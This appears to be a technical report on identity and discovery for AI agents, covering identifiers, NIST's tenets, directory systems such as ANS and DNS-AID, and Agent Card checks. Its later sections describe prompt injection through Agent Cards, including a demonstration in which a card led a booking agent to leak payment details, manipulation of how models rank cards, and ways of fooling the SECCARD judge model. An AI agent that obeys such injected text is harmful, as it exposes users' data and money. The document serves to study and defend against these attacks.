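| Hardware attestation | The chip's manufacturer | Suitable hardware and an up-to-date list of approved software | Works if the client trusts the manufacturer and knows the approved hash | Can reveal the exact software, and sometimes the machine | The manufacturer withdraws the chip's key and the owner moves the agent |

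These identifiers can be used together. An airline could publish its booking agent's key on its own domain, use SPIFFE between its internal services and add attestation for the part that handles payments. For an unknown seller, the domain is the most practical starting point because both sides already have the software to check it. DIDs become more useful as trustworthy issuers appear.

Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards, regulations and guidelines on how well they meet agents' identity needs. They judged only SPIFFE, together with the related WIMSE work on workloads that span several systems, ready for production, and it handles identity without deciding what an agent may do. They also found that products for issuing and checking agent credentials use incompatible formats and trust different authorities, so a site may be unable to read even an excellent credential.

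### A formal definition of impersonation

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* defines impersonation as presenting a proof that verifies although the identity belongs to another agent. In simplified notation, agent A presents an identifier v with a signature s, and:

Impersonates(A, v, s) holds if and only if check(v, s) = true and owner(v) ≠ A.

The first condition means that the signature verifies under the public key on record for v. The second means that the registry lists another agent as the owner of v. A swindler's agent meets both conditions if it presents the airline's identifier with a signature that verifies.

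A developer implementing this has to be careful about which agent A refers to. The paper's definition uses "AgentX" for the agent presenting the proof, but the theorem that builds on it uses the same name for the victim. If A is the victim, every other agent that honestly presents its own identifier would count as an impostor, because its proof verifies and it is not the victim.

According to the theorem, an attacker without the victim's private key has only a negligible chance of passing as the victim, here the airline. The proof has two cases. If the attacker presents the airline's identifier, it must forge the airline's signature, which a sound signature scheme makes practically impossible. If the attacker presents its own identifier, the signature verifies, but the registry lookup returns the attacker's entry, not the airline's.

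The paper's guarantees rest on six assumptions. If one fails, the damage depends on which:

- The hash function resists collisions. Without this, an attacker could prepare two models with the same hash, submit one for approval and run the other. Identifiers that come from hashed keys could also clash.
- Nobody can forge signatures. Without this, anyone could sign as the airline.
- No two agents share an identifier. Without this, a lookup of the swindler's identifier could return the airline.
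- Fewer than a third of the computers that run the blockchain are faulty or hostile. Without this, honest computers could disagree about who owns an agent or whether a permission still stands.
- Identifiers derive from public keys, and verifiers read only the registry's final state. Without this, an attacker could claim an identifier before its rightful owner, or give the verifier a false record through a cache or lookup service.
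- The time of an action is when the blockchain finalises it, not when someone submits it. Without this, an agent's last purchase could slip in ahead of its owner's cancellation.

The impersonation theorem includes only the assumptions about forged signatures and shared identifiers, but the paper's worked example also depends on the assumption about reading the registry. A careless lookup can therefore undo the guarantee even if the cryptography is sound.

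Key theft is a bigger problem in practice. A thief who copies the airline's private key meets the definition of an impostor, but the theorem covers only attackers who lack the key. Storing the key in hardware that never releases it reduces this risk, as does using credentials that expire quickly.

The theorem also assumes that the verifier expects a particular agent. In the worked example, a rival bot presents its own valid identifier and claims to be a well-regarded trading agent. The verifier notices because the lookup returns a different agent from the one it expected. But the traveller's assistant is looking for any seller with a cheap flight, so it has nothing to compare the result with. It still needs a directory or an issuer to connect the identifier to a real airline.

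### The ten NIST tenets

NIST has been working on agent identity through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how companies might identify agents, which metadata is essential and how agents differ from other software. It drew more than 600 responses. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, says that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts such a project. He also says the field is split between adapting existing standards and starting afresh, with more people in favour of adapting.

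The August post set out the basic position that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, offers ten tenets as a starting blueprint for such systems.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles require every agent to have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, that others can trace back to whoever launched it. Its access must be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human must be involved when the stakes are higher. The agent's permissions must be separate from its decisions about what to attempt. Its actions must be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter.

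In the flight booking, the airline would see that it was dealing with the traveller's assistant, not the traveller. The assistant's permission to pay would end with the purchase. If a seller's page persuaded the model to buy a $900 ticket, a fixed rule outside the model would still refuse anything above $400. NIST considers guardrails insufficient on their own and intends the tenets to work together. For example, to counter a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone tricks a program into using its greater permissions on their behalf, NIST combines delegation, minimal access, separate policy, and access decisions that give the same result every time.

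NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The project is supposed to close the gap through demonstrations in business and consumer settings, and then a practice guide with example implementations. Until then, the tenets are more useful as a list of requirements for buyers and designers than as a test that a product can pass.

They may also take a while to cover strangers' agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary of the concept paper, identifying or managing external agents from untrusted sources was not a goal of the project, though it might be in later versions. NIST has since included consumer uses, such as the traveller's assistant, but it wrote in its August post that businesses have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may struggle to tell it from a human. The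 FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is exploring ways to give agents authenticators bound to their users, but NIST describes that work as early. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords with their agents unless the secure method is just as easy.

### What a valid identity leaves open

Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave, because a model can give different outputs for the same input. The traveller's assistant could hold a genuine key, run approved software and still book the wrong weekend because it misread the request or because a seller's page contained injected instructions. At the FIDO Alliance's 2026 conference, Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov described the same problem with agents that log in with a valid passkey when nobody has verified their specific intent.

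A passport does not prove honest intentions either, but its holder remains the same person between checks. An agent's owner, however, can change its model, instructions or tools overnight. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for one version of this, in which an agent's capabilities change but its level of trust does not. If the assistant's maker adds a payment tool a week after the airline approved the assistant, the DID can stay the same. Fresh attestation could reveal the update if the airline asks for it and knows what to compare it with.

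Otsuka and colleagues define an AI's identity as the continuing relationship between what its owner declares it to be and what observers see it do, together with how confident those observers can be that the two match. This standard is hard to meet on an open network. The airline sees the assistant for a few seconds and knows nothing of its other dealings, so it has little behaviour to compare with the declaration.

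Agents are also harder to identify because they can be copied. An operator can run one configuration as thousands of instances, and if they all use the same key, the airline cannot tell them apart. If one misbehaves, cancelling the key would cut off every other traveller who uses the assistant. Giving each instance its own certificate lets the operator tell them apart, but the airline has to trust the operator to keep the certificates separate. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without binding it to hardware. Many agents also keep no memory between sessions, so the credential may be all that connects the assistant that booked a flight with the one that later asks to cancel it.

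### Pseudonymous agents and responsible owners

A permanent, checkable identity can harm honest users. If an assistant shows the same identifier to every site, airlines, pharmacies and employers could combine their records into a profile of its user. A seller might raise the fare for someone who has already searched for it three times. People looking for a clinic, a lawyer or a new job have stronger reasons for privacy. Today they can often read these sites without giving a name, but they would lose that freedom if agents browsed for them and every agent had to identify its principal.

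A pseudonym is a stable name with no public link to a legal identity. It lets a site recognise a returning agent, record its behaviour and block it if necessary. Using a separate pseudonym for each site keeps most of these benefits and makes it harder for sites to combine their records. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes a design in which an agent can show an auditor its identifier and its owner's identifier while withholding its model and performance data. Developers can add zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. But every disclosure in the design includes the agent's DID, so two sites that deal with the same agent could match their records.

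The objection to pseudonymous agents is that they can cause real losses. SpruceID, a company that sells identity technology, argues that every agent needs a unique identifier tied to the organisation that owns it and, through a chain of delegation, to a responsible legal person. The agent would keep its identity from task to task, but its permissions would expire with each one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* has the owner sign a record of ownership, which makes it hard to disown the agent later. But the owner may also be pseudonymous. The paper accepts that its protocol can establish who is liable but can't force them to pay, except from any money they locked up in advance.

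One compromise is for an issuer to check the traveller's passport and give the assistant a credential that confirms only that a real, identified person is behind it. The issuer would disclose the name if a court ordered it. This protects the traveller's privacy from the airline, but it leaves the issuer holding a large store of sensitive data and shuts out people without accepted documents. A deposit needs no documents, but it favours people who can afford one and covers losses only up to its value.

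Buyers need to reveal less about themselves than sellers do. An airline that quotes a fare needs little more than a limit on how many requests each agent sends. Even to issue a ticket, it doesn't need an identifier that the buyer's agent also uses on other sites. A seller that takes money from strangers has a weaker claim to anonymity, and a buyer's agent can reasonably refuse to pay one that has neither an identifiable business nor a sufficient deposit behind it.

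## List agents in directories that resist impostors

The traveller's assistant can check an airline's key only after it has learned where the airline's booking agent is. If it gets the wrong address, it may carry out every check correctly on a swindler's agent. A client can get an address in five main ways:

- **A fixed location on a known domain.** The client fetches the Agent Card or another identity document from a standard path on the airline's site. The W3C Community Group for agent protocols favours this approach because a new travel service can join by hosting a file, without an agreement with each platform or a central body.
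- **A curated list.** Someone chooses the entries. For example, GitHub's Copilot assistant can search a catalog that GitHub curates, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*.
- **A searchable directory.** The operator collects entries from many publishers and ranks them against a request such as "book a flight to New York".
- **Records in the domain name system (DNS).** DNS translates names into network addresses, and a domain's owner can add records that describe its agents. As Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) points out, this works even if the domain has no website.
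- **A decentralised registry.** Many computers share the index, so no single one holds it all. AGNTCY (2026) does this with a distributed hash table, and other projects use a blockchain.

A traveller who wants a cheap flight from any seller has no domain to start from, so whoever runs the search decides which sellers the assistant considers. Most agents can't yet search this widely. According to Tech Times' *AI Agent Discovery Gets Open DNS Standard* (2026), they nearly always rely on an address that a developer typed in or on one vendor's registry.

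### A lookup in the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to a domain name. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes the current draft. The draft's lead author works at GoDaddy, which sells domain names.

Suppose an airline wants to list its agent at booking.airline.example. It sends a registration authority the domain, a version number, at least one address for the agent and a request for a certificate. The registration authority checks that the airline controls the domain, much as a certificate authority does. The airline then gets two certificates. A public certificate authority signs the one for the domain, and a private certificate authority signs the one for this version of the agent, under the name ans://v1.0.0.booking.airline.example. The registration authority also signs a record of the registration and sends it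 to a transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but not edit. Finally, the airline publishes a set of DNS records that the registration authority prepared.

The traveller's assistant can then look up the agent:

1. It asks DNS for the agent's ANS records, keeps those for A2A and picks the highest version. The record tells it where to find the Agent Card.
2. It connects and checks the domain's certificate, as a browser would. The draft calls this level of checking Bronze.
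3. It compares the certificate with a fingerprint that the airline has published in DNS, a method called DANE. The fingerprint counts only if the domain uses DNSSEC, which adds a chain of signatures from the root of DNS down to the airline's records. This is Silver.
4. It obtains proof that the registration is in the log, checks the log operator's signature and confirms that the registration is still active. This is Gold.

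Silver stops an attacker who has tricked a certificate authority into issuing a certificate for the airline's domain but cannot change the airline's DNS records. Gold also shows which version the airline registered and when. The levels describe what the client checked, so an assistant could accept Bronze to read a fare and require Gold before it pays.

### A lookup in DNS-AID

*DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes DNS-AID, a way to find agents through DNS without a registration authority or a log. The assistant sends a DNS query for the airline agent's name. The answer contains the host, port and protocol, the location of a file describing what the agent can do, and a hash of that file. The airline signs these records with DNSSEC, and the assistant or its DNS service verifies the signatures. The assistant uses a second query to fetch the fingerprint of the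 agent's certificate. It then connects, compares the certificate with the fingerprint and downloads the description, which it must reject if the hash does not match.

If the assistant has been given an airline but not a specific agent, it can query a standard name, _index._agents followed by the airline's domain, to find an index of the airline's agents. If it has only a request for a flight, it needs an outside search service.

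DNSSEC and fingerprints are both optional. Mozley and colleagues consider requiring fingerprints impractical on the open internet because too few domains publish them, so most clients would fall back on ordinary certificate checks. The project's software also leaves both checks off by default, according to its documentation on Socket, a site that reviews software packages. A developer who keeps the defaults therefore gets little more protection against a false address than a person with a browser.

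The ANS registration authority establishes only who an agent is, and leaves its quality and conduct to auditors and reputation services. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but overstate what ANS does when they say clients can use it to learn whether to trust an agent. They describe ANS as a complement to DNS-AID, which clients use to find where to connect.

### A lookup in OpenAgenet

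OpenAgenet is a governed network, so operators need permission to run its directories. It identifies agents by decentralized identifiers (DIDs) instead of domain names. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute.

To join, the airline proves to a Registrar that it controls its private key, and the Registrar signs a credential to confirm this. A central service called Root checks the credential and the Registrar's authority, then signs a package containing the accepted version of the agent's identity. Discovery nodes download the package, verify Root's signature and list the agent if it belongs to a subject area they are approved to serve, so a node approved only for manufacturing could not list the airline.

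When the assistant searches for a flight, the Discovery node signs the results. The assistant verifies that signature, checks that the results are recent, and verifies Root's signature on the package of the seller it picks. It then signs its request, which names the seller so that nobody can redirect the request to another agent.

A committee decides who may run Registrars and Discovery nodes, and a blockchain records its decisions. An operator needs both an active entry on the blockchain and a valid credential from Root, so the committee can suspend a Registrar before its credential expires.

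A snapshot of the public pilot contains 22,088 resources. Only 4,724 are agents, and most of the rest are MCP servers. In tests on a single computer, about 5,000 new entries passed through the whole system in 21 to 24 seconds. These figures show that the process works at a moderate scale, but they don't measure how well it keeps out impostors.

### How ARD relates to ANS

The Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) specification covers search, which ANS and DNS-AID leave to other systems. A publisher puts a catalog of its agents and tools at a fixed path on its domain. Registries collect these catalogs and answer searches in plain language. Companies including GoDaddy, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face developed ARD.

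In *Building the Open Agentic Web*, Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, describes ARD as the discovery layer and ANS as the identity layer. Sine writes that ANS publishes its catalogs in ARD's format and offers an ARD search interface. The traveller's assistant could then find a seller through ARD and verify its domain through ANS before paying. But ARD does not depend on ANS, since publishers can also identify themselves with a DID or a SPIFFE name.

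According to ARD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a registry must verify that a catalog belongs to the domain it names, so a file on untrusted.com cannot pass as Google's. Any further trust depends on what the registry chooses to list. Clients must not read the relevance score in search results as a safety rating, because a scammer can easily write a description that perfectly matches "cheap flight to New York".

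Agent Community objects in *ARD Finds the Agent, AID Proves It* (2026) that an ARD client relies on a registry's copy of someone else's catalog. Signatures on the catalog entries are optional, so a linked group of registries is only as reliable as its least careful member. Agent Community maintains an alternative called AID, in which the agent signs a fresh challenge with a key its domain has published in DNS. The objection is fair if the client checks nothing beyond the search result, but an ANS check would also address most of the problem.

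Few publishers use ARD so far. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) looked for catalogs on 37,751 reachable domains in July and found nine publishers, none of which followed the specification fully. Of the eleven organisations credited as contributors, only two had published a catalog.

### Lookalike names and names claimed early

Courtney and colleagues open their draft with a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker registers a domain that resembles the supplier's and gets a valid certificate for it. ANS alone would not stop this attacker, who controls the lookalike domain and so can pass the domain check, publish signed DNS records and obtain a genuine log entry. The payment agent could complete all the Gold checks and still pay the wrong company.

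The missing evidence would link the domain to the organisation. ANS lets a registrant supply a certificate whose issuer has checked the company as well as the domain, or a legal entity identifier (an international code for a registered organisation). Both are optional, and they help only a client that knows which organisation it wants. An assistant looking for a particular airline is safer taking the domain from an independent source, such as the traveller's previous ticket.

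Rules against duplicate names do not stop an impostor from using a similar name. The naming service in *TessIndex* (2026) issues a new identifier if two agents' identifiers collide, but a name one letter away from the airline's is not a duplicate. An unrelated draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the body that sets internet standards, describes a peer-to-peer naming system also called ANS.

If a directory gives names to whoever asks first, squatters can claim the airline's name before the airline joins. Proof of domain control prevents this for names based on domains, and *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) makes it a condition of registration. Other systems rely on whoever runs the directory to prevent squatting. In *NANDA Adaptive Resolver* (2025), separate organisations own the name spaces, and outsiders can trust a name only as far as they trust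 the owner of its space.

When directories check domains, the race to claim names moves from the directory to domain registration. A squatter can buy a domain such as airline-agent.com if the airline has not, and new domain endings create more names to defend. Agent Community is organising a bid to run one of them, .agent.

A thief can also take over the airline's real domain by getting into the airline's account with the company that sold the domain. *Domijn* (2026), a study of this risk in the Netherlands, found more than 1,000 sellers behind about 9,000 popular .nl domains. A change made through any reseller reaches the central registry, like one made through a registrar, so the airline's identity depends on the security of that account.

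ANS repeats the domain check whenever an agent renews its certificate or registers a new version, and it monitors the domain's ownership records. But a thief who controls the DNS records would pass the check and could leave the listed owner unchanged, so the monitoring might miss the theft. If a new operator registers an agent at a domain where another operator already has one, the authority must also revoke the earlier registration. This rule makes sense when a domain is sold, but it would let a thief remove the airline's own listing.

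### Stale entries and false capabilities

A directory may keep sending clients to an address the airline has abandoned, or to a version with a known security hole. The usual countermeasure is to sign and date each record and recheck it regularly. Hugging Face's *Agentic Resource Discovery* (2026) describes a simple form of this, a search service that returns only applications running at the time.

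DNS records carry a time limit for caching, which is one hour in DNS-AID's examples, so a client may use an old address for up to an hour after a change. ANS adds a monitor that compares the live records with the log. The draft sets targets of 24 hours for detecting a DNS change and five minutes for showing a certificate as revoked. A 24-hour delay could give a swindler who takes over an abandoned address time to sell many worthless tickets.

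A current entry can also be unsafe. ANS lets an agent's old and new versions stay active together and sets no deadline for retiring the old one. A client that follows the lookup rules will pick the newest version, but one with a saved address may keep using the old version until the airline revokes it.

False listings are harder to catch, because the seller may be who it claims to be. The original *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed that the registration authority check the owner's legitimacy and agents prove their capabilities with zero-knowledge proofs. The second version drops the capability proofs and, if the seller submits a description, stores a hash of it in the log. The hash can show that the description has not changed since registration, but not that it was true. DNS-AID's hash has the same limit, and a file that matches it may still contain a prompt injection.

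Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a blockchain can give organisations a shared record of identities and credentials, but cannot establish whether information is true or a tool is safe to use.

A curator who reviews agents before listing them checks more. The curator could confirm that a seller has a travel agency licence, or buy a test ticket. But the seller can change its agent the day after the review. ANS requires a new version number for every change to an agent's software, but a dishonest seller can hide a change, and the draft leaves the technology for detecting this to future work. Reviews also take time and money. Microsoft compares curated directories to the hand-made lists of websites on the early web, which could not keep up as the web grew.

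### A compromised operator

An attacker who breaks into a directory can send customers who look up an airline there to a false agent. A client can detect this if it knows the airline's real domain and checks the result against the airline's own DNS records. An omission is much harder to detect, because a directory that hides an honest seller can still return correctly signed results for all the others.

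ANS uses its log to make tampering visible. The log operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains, which it signs. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the other hash needed at each level, and the client recomputes the root. For a log with n entries, the proof contains about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. If the operator alters an old entry, the root changes, and anyone who kept an earlier signed root can detect the change.

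A compromised registration authority can still register a swindler's agent under the airline's name, and the log will record it like any real registration. Each entry identifies the server that processed the registration, which helps auditors find everything an attacker touched. The authority is not allowed to edit the certificate fingerprints in the airline's DNS, so the false agent should fail the Silver check if the airline has published a fingerprint. But somebody, ideally the airline, has to watch the log for false entries, and the traveller may have paid by the time anyone notices.

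Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that these protections fail if the registration authority and the log operator collude, and the same company may run both. They propose publishing the log's root on an independent ledger. This would expose any attempt to rewrite old entries, but the two could still add a false new one. If an agent cannot reach the log, it falls back to Silver and records the fallback, so an attacker who can block the connection can remove the Gold check.

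OpenAgenet concentrates more trust in one place. According to its own white paper, a stolen Root key or a captured committee could produce evidence that looks valid. The paper proposes careful key storage, votes that need approval from several members, and audits, but these only reduce the risk.

### Who should control the directories

A few curated directories could exclude many impostors, but their operators could also exclude competitors. Open directories admit both.

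The case for curated registries comes largely from companies that sell them. InformatiqueNews' *DNS-AID transforme le DNS en annuaire pour agents IA* reports that AWS, Microsoft, Google and IBM all offer governed registries, mostly tied to their own platforms. ARD's FAQ argues that a scammer cannot add an entry to a registry whose operator chooses what to list. Google promotes its Agent Registry as a way for businesses to control which outside services their agents contact.

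Microsoft says that "whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set", and presents this as an advantage for companies that run their own. Such a company can combine internal agents, approved suppliers and selected public services in one directory. A traveller would normally use someone else's directory, whose operator could hide a cheaper airline. Microsoft also opposes walled catalogs and wants many discovery services to coexist.

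After a discussion with 25 senior figures from cloud companies, domain sellers, governments and standards bodies, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warns that a few platforms or foreign-controlled registries could decide which agents anyone can find, and that proprietary directories could displace open ones. It wants governments to require platforms to support at least one open discovery standard, and it promotes DNS-AID. In Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* (2026), Scott Courtney of GoDaddy argues that DNS has worked for 30 years because no single operator owns it. GoDaddy and the network company Infoblox also want trust decisions to rest on evidence that anyone can verify, not on one vendor's reputation scores, according to Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS*.

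These advocates have commercial interests too. GoDaddy gains if every business needs a domain for its agents. Infoblox, which wrote the first DNS-AID code, launched a commercial product based on it a week after the Linux Foundation adopted the project. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* reports that Verisign and Identity Digital, which run domain registries, have submitted rival proposals. Agent Community, which is bidding for .agent, argues that whoever certifies agents should not have agents of its own. This rule is reasonable, but it would also suit Agent Community.

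Open systems still need someone to make decisions. The Linux Foundation took in ANS on 10 November 2026, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026). The move gives the project a more neutral home than GoDaddy. But the April draft had not settled how to allocate names, what to charge, who resolves disputes or who looks after the root certificate. The IETF held a session on agent discovery in July, but by September it had not formed a working group to choose among the proposals.

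The two sides could partly agree on a system in which anyone can obtain a verifiable identity and competing directories choose which agents to recommend. ARD allows for this by letting one registry refer a client to another, but in API Evangelist's test of four registries, every referral led to another index run by the same operator. Until referrals between competitors work, the traveller's assistant can query two directories with different owners and then check the chosen seller through the seller's own domain.

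## Check an agent's description of itself before choosing it

A search for a flight to New York might return five sellers, and the traveller's assistant has to choose one before exchanging messages with any of them. Most of its information about them comes from their Agent Cards, which the sellers wrote themselves. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* compares these to business cards, since anyone can print one saying they are a doctor.

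*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how a client agent usually chooses a provider. The agent downloads the candidates' cards and puts their free text into its language model's context. The model compares the descriptions and picks a provider without human review. The client contacts the provider only afterwards, so a dishonest seller can win the traveller's business, or inject instructions, with the card alone.

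Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates such an injection in a simulated hotel booking. To plan the booking, the client agent gave its model the traveller's details, the stored cards of every agent it knew, and a set of tools, one of which could send data to any web address. Instructions in one card's description led the model to send the traveller's name, travel dates and payment card details to an outsider before passing the booking to the hotel agent as usual. Because the model reads every stored card, a card could in principle do this even if the client chose another seller. The client had also given the model the payment details and the tool for sending them, neither of which it needed to compare hotels.

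Keysight, which sells security testing software, reports a single demonstration and no success rate. Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar studied card poisoning in a controlled test system in 2026. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, that study showed that manipulated cards can redirect a client to an attacker's address, and it compared ways to detect such cards. Both projects show that the attack can work, but not how often it would work against the clients people use.

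### What an Agent Card contains

An A2A 1.0 card has 14 fields, eight of them required:

| Field | Required | Free text | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | Yes | The agent's name |
| description | Yes | Yes | What the agent is for |
| skills | Yes | Yes | For each skill, a name, a description, tags and optional sample requests |
| provider | No | Yes | The company's name and website |
| capabilities | Yes | In part | Technical features, such as streaming, and any extensions |
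| securitySchemes | No | In part | Login methods |
| securityRequirements | No | No | Which login methods a client must use |
| supportedInterfaces | Yes | No | Addresses for sending tasks, in order of preference |
| version | Yes | No | The agent's version number |
| defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | Yes | No | File types the agent accepts and returns |
| signatures | No | No | Digital signatures on the card |
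| documentationUrl, iconUrl | No | No | Links to documentation and a logo |

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues count only the first four as free text. But extensions and login methods also have free-text descriptions, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for A2A's data formats. A client that cleans only the obvious fields before giving its model the whole card would leave these descriptions unchecked.

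Some claims on a card are easy to test. A client can check push notification support with one call, because an agent that doesn't declare it must return an error when a client requests notifications. Skills are harder to test because A2A gives them no standard meaning. Two sellers can describe the same booking service in different words, and the client's model has to guess whether they match. Ghumare compares a card's sample requests to product copy, since other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

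The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets a provider declare that it requires no login. A provider that requires login can offer logged-in clients an extended card with extra skills, and checking the public card doesn't cover the extended one.

### What a signature proves

Someone who alters or replaces a card can send the client's calls to another machine, remove a login requirement or list abilities the agent lacks, according to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for AG2, a toolkit for building agents. Ghumare describes "shadowing", in which a swindler copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The traveller's assistant would see the airline's real name, skills and logo, but send the booking to the swindler.

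A client that already has the airline's key can detect a changed address, because the change makes the signature check fail. The signature also stays with the card when a directory stores a copy, whereas an encrypted connection protects the card only while it travels between machines. The specification allows several signatures on one card so that a company can change keys without a gap. It also forbids clients from relying on expired or revoked keys. Clients may keep their own store of trusted keys instead of fetching the key that the card points to.

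In AG2's toolkit, developers opt in to signing cards and verifying them separately, so an airline's signature does not protect a client whose developer left verification off. An attacker can also fool a client that accepts unsigned cards by deleting the signature from the airline's card, changing the address and publishing the result. The client would notice only if it knew that the airline signs its cards.

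A signature proves where a card came from and that it hasn't been altered, but not that its claims are true or its text is safe to read. If attackers break into the airline's website and replace its card, checking the signature reveals the replacement only if they couldn't also reach the signing key. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider such a break-in worse than a new fraudulent site, because the false card inherits any approval the airline has already earned.

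### Wording can decide who gets the booking

A card can distort the choice of agent even without hidden instructions. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* with 106 flight-booking requests. They duplicated a flight-booking agent's card, changed one feature, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro which agent should get each request.

In the first trial, the researchers tripled the length of one agent's name without changing its meaning. The models chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time. In the second, the researchers pasted the same description into one card three times. The models chose that card 89.6% of the time, although the repetition added no information about the service. The models gave the remaining requests to a general coordinating agent and never chose the card with a single copy.

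The other two trials tested tone. When one description was positive and the other negative, the models picked the positive one about 98% of the time. A person would also avoid a seller that described itself negatively, so this result is less alarming than it looks. The more useful trial compared two descriptions of similar length and tone, and the models still chose the more positive one 84% of the time.

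These percentages may not carry over to other clients. Qiao and colleagues used two models that were already old by October 2026, in a small local setup. They report no trial with identical cards or with the cards in reverse order, so position in the list may explain part of the effect. But other experiments found similar effects. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), a few sentences about an agent's personality raised its share of selections from 0% to 100%, although its stated abilities stayed the same.

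Telling the model to ignore advertising may not help much. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), a study of how models choose tools from public listings, found that a warning in the model's standing instructions changed the behaviour of only one model in five. It recommends that directories put abilities and limits in structured fields, keep sales text away from the model making the choice, and randomise the order of listings. An honest airline would also benefit, because it would no longer have to match its competitors' promotional language.

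### The 310 cards on the public web

To find out what real cards contain, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried to fetch one from each of 36.1 million registered domains from a March 2026 web index. They found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

The count is probably low. A survey of registered domains can miss agents on subdomains, such as booking.airline.example, and it misses cards that companies share privately. The validity check also required all eight fields of version 1.0, so it would have rejected cards written only for version 0.3, which have a single address instead of a list of interfaces.

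Two people independently labelled each of the 310 cards as benign, suspicious or malicious, and they agreed on 300. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.804, where 1 is perfect agreement. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussion, the final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein. Among ordinary marketing claims, its description said that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. This attempts to steer the client's model, but it is mild compared with stealing payment details. The survey therefore found little sign of serious attacks through public cards so far. It cannot show that the other agents are honest, because the labellers judged only the text and would have marked a fraudulent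 agent as benign if its card was plain and well written.

### Ten ways to manipulate a card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used these cards and earlier research to define ten attacks in three groups. They also built SECCARD, a checker that uses fixed rules for some attacks and a language model, the judge, for others.

| Group | Attack | Example in a flight search | Main detector |
|---|---|---|---|
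| Manipulate selection | Indirect injection | The description gives the assistant's model orders | Judge |
| | Ranking manipulation | The seller makes unsupported claims of accuracy or superiority | Judge |
| | Evaluator manipulation | The text asks security checkers to approve the card | Judge |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | The seller offers bookings it cannot make | Judge |
| | Skill chaining | One skill reads itineraries and another sends files, which together could leak the traveller's data | Judge |
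| | Out-of-context skills | A flight agent also offers cryptocurrency transfers | Rules and judge |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Lookalike or invisible characters disguise the text | Rules |
| | Context pollution | Pages of harmless text bury an instruction | Rules |
| | URL pivot | The address for bookings leads to someone else's server | Rules |
| | Metadata gaps | Fields are missing or contradict each other | Rules |

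Two of these are hard to define. Ranking manipulation includes phrases such as "industry-leading", which honest companies use all the time, so whoever runs the checker has to decide how much boasting to tolerate. Skill deception can be detected only if something in the text reveals the lie, so the checker will miss a swindler who copies an honest seller's description word for word.

### How SECCARD works

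SECCARD examines a card before the client's main model sees it. Its first layer discards any card that is missing any of the eight required fields.

The second layer has two parts. One applies fixed rules. It converts lookalike characters to ordinary letters, then searches for seven kinds of warning sign:

- phrases that give instructions
- superlatives and unsupported figures
- mentions of sensitive actions, such as transferring funds
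- suspicious addresses
- invisible or unusual characters
- very long descriptions
- skills that share little vocabulary with the agent's description

Each sign adds to a card's score. A card counts as benign if it scores below 3, suspicious from 3 to 7, and malicious at 8 or more. This part of the check doesn't use a language model, so prompt injection doesn't work on it.

The other part is the judge, a separate model with no tools and no memory of earlier cards. It receives the card's name, description, provider, web addresses and skills, enclosed in markers that label them as untrusted, and returns one of the same three verdicts. The rules rated the Einstein card only suspicious, while judge models detected the attempt to steer recommendations and classified the card as malicious. SECCARD doesn't specify how to combine the two parts. A client might accept benign cards automatically and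 hold the rest for review.

The design has two weak points that a client can partly fix. First, SECCARD cuts the judge's input off at 6 kilobytes, which was enough to hold more than 95% of the surveyed cards in full. If the client's main model reads all of a longer card, it reads text the judge never saw, so the client should pass on only what the judge approved. Second, an injection can fool the judge into approving a card, which the main model will then read. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues argue that such an injection doesn't affect the main model because the two models are separate, but that separation applies to the judge's tools and memory, not to the card.

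### What the tests measured

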